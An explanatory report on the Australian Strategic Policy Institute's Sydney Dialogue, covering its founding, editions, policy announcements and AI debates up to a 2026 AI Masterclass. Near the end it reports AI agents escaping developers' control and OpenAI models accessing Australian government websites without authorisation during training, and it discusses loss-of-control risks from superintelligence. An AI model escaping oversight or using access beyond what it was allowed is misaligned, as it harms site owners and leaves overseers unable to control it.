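# The Sydney Dialogue: the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's summit on critical and emerging technology

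## What is the Sydney Dialogue, and how did it begin?

The Sydney Dialogue is a summit on technology and security that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has run since November 2021. It covers what ASPI calls critical, emerging and cyber technologies. A critical technology is one that a government thinks could strongly affect its security, economy or society, such as artificial intelligence (AI), quantum computing or biotechnology. An emerging technology is still developing, and its uses and risks are not yet settled. Ministers, officials, company executives and researchers speak at the event, which emphasises the Indo-Pacific, the region from India to the Pacific islands that Australian policy treats as one strategic area. ASPI has held four full summits, in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and a one-day event on AI under the same name in September 2026.

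The Australian Government set up ASPI in 2001 and owns all of it. The Minister for Defence appoints its governing council, which, according to ASPI's *2025-26 Corporate Plan* (2025), includes nominees of the Prime Minister and the Leader of the Opposition. Under its charter, ASPI's purposes are to offer government an alternative source of advice on defence and strategy, contribute to public debate, and train people in the field. In an opening statement to a Senate committee, ASPI said that it exists to provide alternative and contestable advice, and that its analysts publish judgements in their own names because the institute holds no views of its own. ASPI, which convenes the Dialogue, is therefore government-owned but not an arm of government. It is small, with 66 staff in June 2025 according to its *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025). Its technology researchers run the Critical Technology Tracker,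 a website that compares countries' research performance in 64 technologies.

### The founding

ASPI came up with the idea for the summit and then had to persuade the government. The fullest account is *Introducing a new global technology initiative* (2020), which ASPI published on its commentary site, The Strategist, on the day the government announced the event. ASPI dates the idea to 2018 and recalls that governments were having to make large decisions about new technologies, while their politicians and officials had trouble finding advice or learning from what other countries had done.

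ASPI gave several reasons for that. No international agency leads on technology, and formal negotiations between states move more slowly than either the technology or states' use of it. Chief executives in the United States and China made decisions every day that other countries struggled to keep up with. Specialists in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, space and cyberspace argued among themselves, usually within one region, and governments, companies and civil-society groups mostly talked to their peers. ASPI thought the pandemic had widened the gap.

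ASPI also argued that people knew where the United States, China and Europe stood on technology but heard very little about where policy was heading in India, Japan or Indonesia. ASPI's *About The Sydney Dialogue*, written for the 2025 edition, repeats the point but widens the list to India, Japan, Southeast Asia and Oceania. This is the part of the founding case that an outsider can most easily check, by looking at who gets to speak, and the results are mixed. The page advertises six past speakers by name. Three are serving or former prime ministers of India, Japan and Samoa. The only speaker from Southeast Asia is Maria Ressa, co-founder of the Philippine news site Rappler, who is not a head of government. The other two, Kaja Kallas, who spoke as Prime Minister of Estonia, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, could already get a hearing elsewhere.

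ASPI consulted politicians, governments, businesses and civil-society groups for almost two years before the announcement. In 2020 it reported that everyone it spoke with was "in furious agreement that there was a global gap", though nobody was sure what to do about it. But in *Plugging the gap in critical technologies*, published in The Strategist in April 2023, it recalled that "not all stakeholders saw the global gap we were trying to fill". The later, less flattering account is probably more accurate, since it fits better with ASPI's remark in 2020 that getting the summit onto the government's agenda had not happened overnight.

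Foreign Minister Marise Payne announced the Dialogue on 23 December 2020. Much like ASPI, she argued in the release, *Australia strengthens global discussion on cyber and critical technology* (2020), that large international conferences already existed for traditional security and economics, but political leaders, industry experts, academics and civil society had nowhere to meet on cyber and critical technology. She promised government support and called the event the world's premier summit in its field, though the first one was still eleven months away. ASPI described that status as an ambition. It hoped the Dialogue would in time become for technology what the Shangri-La Dialogue is for defence, and also match the Raisina Dialogue on foreign policy. The International Institute for Strategic Studies gathers defence ministers and officers at Shangri-La in Singapore, and the Observer Research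 Foundation runs Raisina in India. ASPI also discouraged speakers from using prepared talking points. It wanted leaders to set out new ideas, name their red lines and signal shifts in policy before they made them.

Morrison (2021) wrote in *Message from the former Prime Minister* that the first meeting would focus on the Indo-Pacific "and specifically on India". Scott Morrison, then still Prime Minister, tied the choice to a partnership that he and the Indian Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, had announced in 2020, with cyber security and critical technology among its priorities. The first Dialogue was therefore diplomatically useful to the Australian Government even before its programme was set.

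### How an edition works

A full summit now lasts two days. The public part consists of keynote addresses, panels, short presentations and "conversations", in which one person interviews another on stage. LittleSis' *Anne Neuberger and 2024 The Sydney Dialogue, ASPI had a generic relationship* records a 2024 conversation between Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, and Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, who coordinates Australia's response to large cyber incidents. Serving officials often lead sessions as well as speak in them. In 2023 Andrew Shearer, the head of Australia's Office of National Intelligence, led a discussion of technology and AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *The Sydney Dialogue To Tackle Technology Competition*, an ASPI release carried by the New Zealand news site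 Scoop.

The summit also has a private programme of closed-door discussions and smaller roundtables. ASPI promoted the 2025 edition with the line "In person, in public, in private". Ministers can address an audience in the public sessions and talk with companies away from one in the private sessions. ASPI typically runs its by-invitation events under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

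The 2023 summit was invitation-only, but ASPI put tickets on sale for 2025. Speakers give interviews to journalists around the sessions, and ASPI's *Partnerships & Sponsors* lists the political news company Politico as media partner for 2025, alongside government and corporate backers. At the 2026 event on AI, two Politico journalists moderated sessions, including an interview with an envoy of the AI company Anthropic.

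The public record of what people said at the Dialogue is incomplete. ASPI's *Past Sessions* has sections for sessions from 2023 and podcasts from 2024, but none for 2021 or 2025. The Strategist's series on the event includes an edited text of the speech that Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister and Defence Minister, gave to open the 2023 summit. ASPI's *Press* collects newspaper coverage and releases from 2021, 2023 and 2024, and stops in September 2024. The closed sessions follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. ASPI says that governments and companies form new partnerships at the Dialogue, but outsiders have little means of tracing any formed in closed sessions.

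ASPI also doesn't say how many people attend the Dialogue. Its 2024–25 annual report gives figures for staff, publications, podcast listeners and social-media followers, but lists the 2024 summit by title and date without an attendance figure. Its releases for the 2023 and 2024 summits don't give one either. The closest figure is a performance measure in its corporate plan, the attendance of "key government ministers and officials at ASPI events", which has a 2024–25 baseline of 20 across all events. This indicates that ASPI cares about attracting ministers and officials, but not how large the Dialogue is.

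### The editions

The table lists the four summits and the AI Masterclass, a one-day event that ASPI held in Canberra in 2026 as part of the Dialogue.

| Date | Place | Format | Main themes and best-known speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–19 November 2021 | Online | Virtual summit | Cyber and critical technology, with a focus on India and the Indo-Pacific. Scott Morrison, Narendra Modi, former Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe |
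| 4–5 April 2023 | International Convention Centre, Sydney | In person, invitation-only | Cyber and digital governance, space, technology in war, strategic competition. Richard Marles, Kaja Kallas, Samoan Prime Minister Fiamē Naomi Mata'afa, Eric Schmidt |
| 2–3 September 2024 | Sydney | In person, with public and closed sessions | Generative AI, cyber security, disinformation and elections, hybrid threats, climate security. Eric Schmidt, Anne Neuberger, AI researcher Connor Leahy |
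| 4–5 December 2025 | Sydney | In person, with tickets, closed sessions and roundtables | AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, space, hybrid warfare, supply chains, the effect of technology on work |
| 14 September 2026 (AI Masterclass) | Canberra | One day, six panels and five interviews | Frontier AI, sovereign AI, safety, defence, China, adoption in the region. Ministers Andrew Charlton and Tim Ayres; Abigail Bradshaw of the Australian Signals Directorate; executives of OpenAI and Anthropic |

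The first edition seems to have been entirely online. In its *Announcement by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute* (2023) of the second summit, ASPI wrote that it had held the first one virtually because of Covid restrictions, and mentioned no audience in Sydney. Payne had already said in December 2020 that the first Dialogue would be virtual. The online format probably helped with the guest list, because a prime minister can record or stream a speech far more easily than fly to Australia to give one. The April 2023 meeting was therefore the first to be held in person in Sydney.

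The Dialogue's themes have followed current events. Its official description first included space in 2023. ASPI's *Announcement by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute* (2024) listed generative AI first among the technologies and included a second theme, the more than 80 national elections due that year. By 2026, AI had its own day. ASPI's *TSD Artificial Intelligence Masterclass* (TSD is ASPI's abbreviation for the Dialogue) describes the whole Dialogue as a forum on cyber and critical technologies "with a particular focus on AI", a phrase that ASPI did not use in its description of the 2025 summit.

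ASPI's annual report dates the 2024 summit to 14–15 August in an annex but to 2–3 September in its chapter on events. The September dates are right, since ASPI's live-stream page dates a keynote session to 2 September and newspaper reports cluster around the same days. ASPI's *The Sydney Dialogue to Return in October* (2025), released on 24 February that year, announced the 2025 summit for 8–9 October. ASPI later moved it to 4–5 December, and its summit pages give the new dates without a reason for the change. The summit went ahead, and ASPI's *Past Events* now lists it under 4 December.

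### An annual event?

ASPI has called the Dialogue annual since first announcing it, and still did so for 2025, but it uses the word loosely, as it held no summit in 2022. In January 2023, fourteen months after the first summit, ASPI announced "the second Sydney Dialogue". In the same release, its executive director, Justin Bassi, called the Dialogue the leading annual global forum for technology policy. ASPI later described the 2025 edition as the Dialogue's "fourth year", counting summits rather than calendar years, of which 2025 was the fifth.

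Successive summits have been fifteen to seventeen months apart. There was one in each year from 2023 to 2025, but only because the date moved from April to September to December. The 2025 summit was originally scheduled for October, which would have cut the last interval to thirteen months. With gaps longer than a year, a calendar year will eventually have no summit, and 2026 looks like that year. The only event under the Dialogue's name in 2026 was the Masterclass, a one-day event in Canberra on a single technology, much smaller than a full summit.

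As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a date for the next Dialogue, and the event's website still advertises December 2025. ASPI has not necessarily dropped the event. In its directors' report for 2024–25, which its chair signed in October 2025, the institute said it would continue to grow its flagship events, including the Sydney Dialogue. Its corporate plan also contains an optional "stretch" target for a summit on Indo-Pacific security, co-hosted with a partner and attended by ministers from at least ten countries. ASPI describes that summit as biennial but does not say whether it means the Dialogue. If the old interval between Dialogues held, the fifth would fall between March and May 2027, just before ASPI's core grant from the Department of Defence ends on 30 June.

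## What have governments used it for?

Governments have mostly used the Sydney Dialogue to launch policies they had already prepared and to present their view of the region to foreign officials and companies. The only large batch of announcements came at the first summit, held online in November 2021, where the Australian Prime Minister released a national technology policy.

### Morrison's keynote

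Morrison (2021) argued in his opening address on 17 November 2021, *Remarks, The 2021 ASPI Sydney Dialogue*, that countries at the leading edge of technology have more economic, political and military power, and so more say over the norms that will govern new technology. He said that Australia, with about 25 million people, would always import most of its technology, and that well-functioning markets could usually supply it. But he said Australia had to be able to count on critical technologies "in good times and bad".

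Morrison's answer was to rely on partners, and he spent much of the speech on the Quad, in which Australia works with India, Japan and the United States, and on AUKUS, which he described as about much more than nuclear submarines. Officials from the three AUKUS countries would give their leaders a work plan within 90 days of the pact's announcement that September. The Strategist's *Morrison says AUKUS will strengthen cooperation on critical technologies* (2021) presented this as important new detail about the pact. That was generous, because the British Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, had also talked of AUKUS moving on to cyber, AI and quantum computing, as Takenaka reported for Reuters that week in *Ex-Japan PM Abe calls for Tokyo's cooperation with AUKUS in AI, cyber*. Morrison mainly added an outline of the work plan, which would cover exchanges of staff and information, joint planning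 and purchasing, and shared research.

The domestic announcements were more concrete. Morrison released a Blueprint for Critical Technologies, an Action Plan to go with it, and Australia's first official list of critical technologies. The Blueprint had four goals:

- secure and affordable access to critical technologies, with a choice of suppliers
- a reputation for Australia as a trusted partner in research and investment
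- protection for Australian research and intellectual property
- open, competitive technology markets in the region

The list had 63 entries, and the government would concentrate on nine at first. The nine included AI, quantum computing, and 5G and 6G communications, according to iTnews' *Australia reveals its critical technologies of national interest*, which found no new regulations in the Blueprint. But the New Zealand High Commission in Canberra listed restrictions on foreign investment among the Action Plan's measures, in a report that became the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia shows technology ambition at Sydney Dialogue* (2021). The Australia Institute, a Canberra think tank, said in its newsletter that critics thought the Blueprint had no substance and grouped it with the pamphlets Morrison had issued on net-zero emissions.

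The only sum of money in the speech was A$70 million, which the government would spend over ten years on a Quantum Commercialisation Hub to turn Australian quantum research into products and find foreign markets for them. Morrison's press release of the same day, *$111 Million Investment To Back Australia's Quantum Technology Future* (2021), gives the total for quantum as A$111 million, the figure that newspapers and diplomats quoted. Morrison also said that he had asked the Chief Scientist, Cathy Foley, to lead work on a first National Quantum Strategy.

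The government launched both the Blueprint and the quantum package at the Dialogue, but it had prepared them beforehand. The Conversation's *Morrison spruiks Australia's potential in quantum technology* (2021) reported the main figures and quoted from the Blueprint on 16 November, the day before the speech. Australia and the United States had already signed a cooperation agreement, the hub's first step. Officials had consulted industry and universities while drafting, according to the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Launch of the Blueprint and Action Plan for Critical Technologies*. The summit may have affected the timing, since a prime minister's keynote gives officials a deadline, but there is no evidence that it affected the content.

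### Why the first summit focused on India

Morrison had tied the Dialogue's focus on India to the partnership he and Modi announced in 2020, whose technology priorities nearly matched the Dialogue's subjects. That year the two governments also agreed on a framework for cooperation on cyber and related critical technologies. India is in the Quad but not in AUKUS, so a summit focused on India also let Australia show that its technology diplomacy reached beyond its oldest allies.

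The two leaders in effect exchanged keynotes. Morrison spoke by video to the Bengaluru Tech Summit, India's largest technology conference, the day he opened the Dialogue, and Modi addressed the Dialogue a day later. *Why India-Australia Technology Cooperation is a Welcome Development*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, treated the two speeches as a pair.

Morrison spoke at the Dialogue and the Bengaluru Tech Summit on the same day, so his Bengaluru announcements are easily credited to the Dialogue. In *Remarks, Bengaluru Tech Summit*, Morrison (2021) said that Australia was seeking to open a consulate-general in the city and that a new Australia-India Centre of Excellence for Critical and Emerging Technology Policy would help the two countries shape the rules for technology. He mentioned neither in his Sydney speech, saying only that he would "expand on some of the complementary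 initiatives with India" at the other summit.

### Modi's address

Modi spoke by video on 18 November, after Morrison introduced him. According to the text on PM India, the Indian Prime Minister's official website, he took the invitation as recognition of India's central role in the Indo-Pacific. He said that technology had become a major instrument of competition between states, and that "technology and data are becoming new weapons". He called openness the greatest strength of a democracy, but warned against letting "a few vested interests" misuse it.

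Most of the speech described five transitions under way in India. First, India was building what he called the world's most extensive public information infrastructure, which included digital identities for more than 1.3 billion people, a payment system called UPI and a plan to bring broadband to 600,000 villages. Second, the government was using digital technology to deliver services and welfare, and had recently used it to help give out over 1.1 billion vaccine doses. Third, India had a start-up ecosystem that he ranked third in the world. Fourth, digital technology was spreading through industry, services and farming. Fifth, India was preparing for the future by working on 5G and 6G, AI, quantum computing and space, and by offering companies incentives to make semiconductors there.

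He then proposed that democracies work together in six areas:

- joint investment in research on future technologies
- trusted manufacturing and supply chains
- closer intelligence and operational cooperation on cyber security, including the protection of critical information infrastructure
- preventing the manipulation of public opinion
- technical and governance standards that fit democratic values
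- rules for governing data and moving it securely across borders

Modi added that such cooperation should recognise "national rights" while promoting trade, investment and the public good. The qualification about national rights matters most for cross-border data flows, because governments disagree about how freely data should move. A state could accept Modi's principle whether or not it wanted to keep its citizens' data within its borders.

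His example was cryptocurrency. He said all democracies should cooperate to make sure that it "does not end up in wrong hands, which can spoil our youth". He didn't say whose hands he meant or whether he wanted a ban, common regulation or just shared information. He also didn't announce any agreement with Australia. The speech is better read as a statement of India's position and an advertisement for its digital systems, which he offered as a model for developing countries.

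### Abe and AUKUS

Shinzo Abe gave the closing keynote on 19 November. He had stepped down as Prime Minister of Japan in 2020 but had just become head of the governing party's largest faction. The Canberra Times' *Former Japanese PM issues regional warning* counted 14 references in his speech to a "free and open" Indo-Pacific, the phrase he had championed in office, and none to the Chinese leadership by name. He said that nobody should abuse technology for oppression or surveillance, and he wanted Japan and Australia to deepen their defence cooperation.

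Abe was most specific about AUKUS. Takenaka reported that he welcomed the pact and said Japan should work with it on cyber capabilities, AI and quantum technologies. In a panel at the same summit, the Australian Home Affairs Minister, Karen Andrews, said she expected room for other trusted partners in those areas of the pact. ASPI had hoped that leaders would use the Dialogue to signal policy shifts early, and the 2021 summit came closest to that when a senior Japanese politician asked for a role in AUKUS and an Australian minister was open to other partners. But Abe no longer spoke for the Japanese government, and the New Zealand diplomats noted that Japan's ambassador in Canberra had already hinted at the idea.

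### What became of the 2021 announcements

Morrison lost office in May 2022, and Anthony Albanese's Labor government reworked most of what he had launched. That August it put the list of 63 technologies out for public comment. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest* (2023) reports on 205 written submissions and a series of roundtables. Many respondents found the list too long to show the government's priorities and were unsure what it was for. Some worried that listing a technology would bring more regulation or closer scrutiny of foreign investment. But venture capital firms were consulting the list when choosing investments, and universities were using it to check the risks of research partnerships. In May 2023 the government replaced the 63 entries with seven broad fields, including AI, quantum technologies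 and clean energy.

The government also replaced the Blueprint, about eighteen months after Morrison launched it at the Dialogue. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Critical Technologies Statement*, which accompanies the shorter list, now sets out the government's approach. It keeps the Blueprint's first goal almost word for word: access to, and choice in, technologies that are secure, reliable and cost-effective. The policy's central aim therefore survived a change of government.

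The quantum strategy, released in May 2023, aimed to build the world's first error-corrected quantum computer in Australia. It came with no new money beyond an existing A$1 billion fund, according to the InnovationAus report *MYEFO withholds funding detail for quantum strategy*. Brookes, in *Govt backs quantum and AI industries with $101m*, described a new Australian Centre for Quantum Growth in that month's budget, focused on commercialisation, and a programme of technology challenges that would start with quantum. The government paid for both by moving money from elsewhere in the industry portfolio. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Investments to grow Australia's critical technologies industries* lists A$19.8 million for the centre and A$40.2 million for the challenges, a total of A$60 million over five years, compared with A$70 million over ten for Morrison's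 hub. Neither Brookes nor the department mentions the hub, and there is no sign that it ever opened under that name. The government later established a national centre called Quantum Australia, whose tasks include commercialisation and international links.

Australia has opened the consulate it promised in Bengaluru, but there is no sign that the promised Centre of Excellence has opened. A year after Morrison's speech, Assistant Foreign Minister Tim Watts repeated both promises at the same conference, according to The News Minute's *Australia to open new consulate in Bengaluru next year* (2022). The government named Hilary McGeachy as its first consul-general there in June 2023, and The News Minute's *Australian Consulate opens in Bengaluru, Hilary McGeachy is Consul-General* reported that the new office was in the city's Ritz-Carlton hotel.

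### Speeches since 2023

No later summit has had a package of announcements like the one in 2021. Speakers have instead tended to make a case shaped by what their government wants from the audience. According to The Strategist's summary of the 2023 speeches, Richard Marles warned that Australia had to build a much stronger technological base, and Kaja Kallas argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown how important it is to secure democracies against malicious cyber actors. Fiamē Naomi Mata'afa opened the second day by discussing the challenges facing small island developing states.

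Marles's speech shows how hard it is to tell whether a speech led to a policy. Within weeks, the government's Critical Technologies Statement listed an Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, which would spend A$3.4 billion over ten years on technology for the armed forces. Marles's warning had called for this kind of programme. But governments don't design programmes of that size in a few weeks, so it is much more likely that Marles was building support for plans already in progress than that the summit prompted them.

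In 2024 officials made the same kind of use of the stage, as in the public conversation between the cyber officials Neuberger and McGuinness.

The fullest account of Australia's outlook by an official came on 5 December 2025, when Andrew Shearer spoke from Tokyo with ASPI's Justin Bassi. Shearer was still Australia's intelligence chief but was about to become ambassador to Japan. In The Strategist's transcript, *Andrew Shearer on Australia's geopolitical challenges*, he called the contest between China and the United States for primacy the most consequential change for Australia in recent decades. He said technology was increasingly the centre of gravity of that contest because it produces every other kind of power, including diplomatic, economic and military power. He pointed to the struggle over semiconductors and the use of rare-earth magnets as a trade weapon.

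Shearer thought the military balance was shifting away from the United States and its allies, making war harder, but not impossible, to deter. He described the next five to ten years as a dangerous window. He also argued against fatalism, saying China and Russia were "not 10 feet tall" and citing corruption in the Chinese armed forces, the absence of about a fifth of senior Communist Party leaders from a recent plenum, and Russia's losses in Ukraine. He said the American alliance increases Australia's freedom of action, disagreeing with those who think it limits it.

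Four days before the Dialogue, Shearer had given a Senate committee his starkest judgement, that the guardrails between competition and conflict were weakening. His remarks at the Dialogue were not an announcement, but he could explain that judgement there at length, to an audience that included many company executives and an interviewer who shared most of his premises.

### Has it built partnerships?

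Australia and India are the obvious test of ASPI's claim that the Dialogue produces new partnerships, because the first summit was largely about them and they have since signed a broader technology agreement. That agreement, the Partnership on Cyber, Critical Technologies and Supply Chains (PACTS), was unveiled on 9 July 2026. Its text, the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Australia-India Partnership on Cyber, Critical Technologies and Supply Chains*, has much in common with Modi's list of 2021. It covers trusted suppliers, cyber security and AI standards, and adds joint projects to bring India's model of digital public services to other Indo-Pacific countries.

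The resemblance is only weak evidence that the Dialogue influenced PACTS, though. PACTS replaces a framework that the two governments agreed in 2020, before the first summit, and its text traces the partnership to that framework and two decades of joint work without mentioning the Dialogue. The leaders announced PACTS during Modi's visit to Melbourne for their annual summit, as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Third Australia–India Annual Summit Joint Statement* (2026) and the Australian Department of Defence's *Strengthening cooperation on defence and security with India* (2026) record. Under the agreement, senior officials meet yearly and report to a deputy secretary in Canberra and a deputy national security adviser in Delhi. With channels like these, the two governments don't need a conference to negotiate. Modi's speech and PACTS most likely overlap because both express priorities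 that India and Australia already shared.

There is less evidence on companies. Google announced a A$1 billion investment programme in Australia in the same week as the 2021 summit, but only the timing connects the two. Shearer said he had spent a lot of time in Australian boardrooms over five years, and that chief executives who once waited for him to offer a briefing now rang to ask for one. He thought many people at the Dialogue would be surprised by how closely the intelligence agencies already worked with industry, which suggests that those relationships had developed outside it.

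Companies may still have formed partnerships in the closed sessions, since they often keep early talks private. Governments are less likely to have done so unnoticed, because they usually publicise the agreements they sign, and no published agreement between governments credits the Dialogue with a role.

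## What has been said there about AI?

In 2021, speakers at the Dialogue usually listed AI alongside quantum computing and 6G. It has since become the event's main subject. Most speakers have treated it as something states compete over, and a few have warned that people could lose control of it.

### 2023: the race with China

The second summit opened in April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, but most of the news from the summit was about hacking, defence and China. Of the 41 articles and releases from that year listed on ASPI's press page, only two have AI in the headline.

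One of the two is about Eric Schmidt, whom Michael Pezzullo, then head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, interviewed at the summit. The Strategist introduced Schmidt as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition with China. The Australian Financial Review gave his view as "China will win AI race if research paused". In March, an open letter had asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Schmidt's argument works only if Chinese labs would have kept training during a pause and were close enough to overtake American labs. American labs didn't pause, yet by 2026 ASPI was describing China as close to the United States on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

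Reuters quoted Schmidt calling China a "new competitor", and he did not present it as an enemy. But security officials did a lot to shape the discussion. Pezzullo's department was responsible for cyber security, and Michael Horowitz of the US Department of Defense led the last session of the first day, a panel on global technology trends.

ASPI presented its own evidence about the race in a session on its Critical Technology Tracker, where Danielle Cave, who ran ASPI's research, and Jamie Gaida, a senior analyst, explained the method behind the rankings. According to ASPI, they also discussed which companies dominate fields such as AI and how Australia compares with other countries. The Tracker became a regular source for the Dialogue's claims about China. Before the 2024 summit, The Strategist reported new results in which China and the United States had "effectively switched places" as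 the leader in research over two decades. But a country can lead in published AI research and still trail in chips or finished models, and in 2026 ASPI itself put China behind on hardware.

### 2024: deepfakes and superintelligence

Justin Bassi opened the 2024 summit by saying that technology was moving too quickly for governments and societies to understand it, let alone respond. The Strategist had run a series of articles in the weeks before, and those on AI were mostly about politics. About four billion people were eligible to vote that year, and one contributor wrote about the fear that deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, would swing elections or destroy trust in them. Another wanted Australia to replace its scattered working groups and separate regulations on disinformation with one integrated approach.

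A third article, on China, took a different view from Schmidt's in 2023. The contributor wrote that Xi Jinping hoped AI would transform China's economy and society, but that it could also have unforeseen disruptive consequences. If that is right, Chinese leaders have their own reasons to be careful with AI, which weakens the assumption that they would race ahead whatever the Americans did.

Schmidt returned that year with a different emphasis. The Mandarin reported that he said policymakers must understand superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "before it's too late". The Australian Financial Review reported his warning that people might have to pull the plug on AI. These comments don't necessarily contradict his 2023 remarks, since someone can oppose a general halt to research and still want to switch off a particular system that has become dangerous. They brought loss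 of control into the summit's news coverage, where it had barely featured before.

Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, and Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, spoke in a session called "AI's well that ends well?", according to LittleSis' *Connor Leahy and 2024 The Sydney Dialogue, ASPI had a generic relationship*. ASPI's David Wroe led the session and also recorded a podcast with Leahy on the sidelines. According to ASPI's summary of the podcast, they discussed the catastrophic risks from a superintelligence that is powerful but "uncontrolled and unaligned", meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. They also discussed what it means for a machine to have goals, and whether developers could keep improving language models just by adding computing power. If more computing power is enough, superintelligence could arrive without any new scientific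 idea, which would make the danger more urgent. Conjecture's proposed remedy was "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build systems that reason in human-like steps which people can follow and limit.

### 2025: who shapes the rules

ASPI has not put the 2025 panels on AI online, so the best guide to how that year's summit framed the subject is Bassi's (2025) foreword, *As technology contest accelerates, let's be among those who shape the rules*. Bassi argued that countries compete to set the rules and standards for technology as well as to invent it. He warned that those that stay out will live under rules set by others, possibly by governments with little regard for individual freedom. He thought the danger had grown because authoritarian states, which used to copy or disrupt new technology, now wanted to lead it. Andrew Shearer argued much the same in his interview at the summit, and the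 summary by his agency, the Office of National Intelligence, titled *ASPI*, singles out AI as central to national power.

Bassi also wrote that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI at least equal to humans at any economically useful task, was "plausibly just a few years away". He was concerned about its effect on work, and cited a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Bassi thought the disruption might be permanent, and wanted governments to start examining radical economic models and new social contracts.

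He expected machines to match people soon, but he did not discuss whether people could control such systems. The dangers he described were unemployment and political chaos, and he acknowledged that some analysts reject what he called the "doomer" view. Although his whole theme was shaping the rules, he named no particular rule that Australia should propose.

### The AI Masterclass

About six weeks before the Masterclass of 14 September 2026, ASPI launched a research programme on AI and security led by Wroe, who also convenes the Dialogue (Cyber Daily, *ASPI launches AI and Security Program to tackle national security challenges*, 2026). Wroe was due to conduct three of the Masterclass's five interviews.

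Little of what was said that day is public. ASPI's *Program* (2026) gives a detailed timetable, but it shows only what was planned. There appears to be no public transcript or recording. The only news report of what anyone said, *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026) from China's state news agency Xinhua, covers two speakers. It refers to "a summit in Canberra" without naming ASPI, but the date, city and speakers match ASPI's event.

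#### Bradshaw on early warning

Abigail Bradshaw heads the Australian Signals Directorate, which gathers electronic intelligence and defends Australian networks. She warned that attackers using AI could exploit the outdated technology that many governments and businesses still run, and urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. Her main point was that Australia has an early warning system for cyber threats but has not yet formalised one for AI, and that intelligence and security agencies would have to work with AI companies to spot risks early.

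She was blunter four days later at a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) quotes her saying the directorate was learning about AI agents escaping their developers' control "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites. She suggested the government could force companies to give it early access to new models so it could test them and propose safety improvements.

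An Australian example became public nine days after the Masterclass, when Zimmermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* that the Prime Minister had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to express "extreme concern". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and explained that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. One of the sites publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI also admitted that it should have handled its response better.

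It isn't clear whether Bradshaw or OpenAI's Ann O'Leary knew about the breach when each spoke in Canberra. Either way, the breach supports Bradshaw's argument, because the companies see such incidents first and a government that relies on voluntary disclosure leaves them to decide when to tell it.

#### Charlton on who should set the limits

Two days before the Masterclass, Amodei called on AI companies to slow development to leave more time to manage the risks, and he set out a three-step framework for doing so, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Three years earlier, Schmidt had warned the Dialogue's audience against a pause.

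Xinhua quotes Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for AI policy, as saying that people shouldn't care much about what individual chief executives say they want. He said this on the day of the Masterclass, probably on its stage. He opposed both "leaving it to the companies" and leaving it to the superpowers.

That is a reasonable position for a middle power, a state that has real influence but is not a great power. But Australia has no frontier lab of its own to regulate, and it hopes to gain leverage by hosting foreign ones. At the parliamentary inquiry, Cameron Gifford of the Prime Minister's department said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train their models in Australia.

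#### What sovereign AI would mean

Much of the timetable concerned sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a country controls or has secure access to, regardless of what other states and firms decide. ASPI planned a panel on what Australia must control itself, what it can leave to partners, and what conditions it should place on foreign investors. It also asked whether an Australian-made frontier model was realistic.

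Charlton's interview was to build on a recent speech about using data centres to "climb up the value chain". This was almost certainly a lecture at the Australian National University a few weeks before. Charlton, in *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture*, estimated that Australians already spend A$5 billion to A$8 billion a year on AI, nearly all of it with foreign companies, and that the bill was roughly doubling every year. There are no official figures. He then followed a typical dollar paid to a frontier company:

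- about 5 cents goes on electricity
- about 10 cents goes on the data centre's buildings, cooling and power equipment
- 35 to 45 cents goes on chips, servers and networking
- the other 40 to 50 cents goes on engineers, software, new models and returns to investors

Australia can supply the first two items, which come to about 15 cents, while foreign firms own most of the rest. Charlton wanted to use the data centres to bargain with. The government already asks operators of large data centres to give local start-ups and researchers computing power on favourable terms. He and the Industry Minister, Tim Ayres, were working to make that compulsory.

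He also argued that Australian firms could now compete by adapting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He said that the strongest of these performed nearly as well as the most capable models at about a third of the price, and that open-weight models were now used almost as much as closed ones. He based the claim about use on data from OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many models. Those data probably overstate the open-weight share, because they leave out what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

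ASPI planned to discuss the same kind of model as a security problem. Its panel on China was to cover Chinese developers' preference for open-weight releases, how these releases affect global competition over AI adoption, and the risks for countries that come to rely on them. It would also consider the limits on China's computing power and the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. An Australian start-up can run a Chinese open-weight model on Australian machines, where nobody in Beijing can switch it off, but it still has to trust how Chinese developers trained the model. Charlton mentioned security risks in his lecture but did not say how he would weigh them against the lower price.

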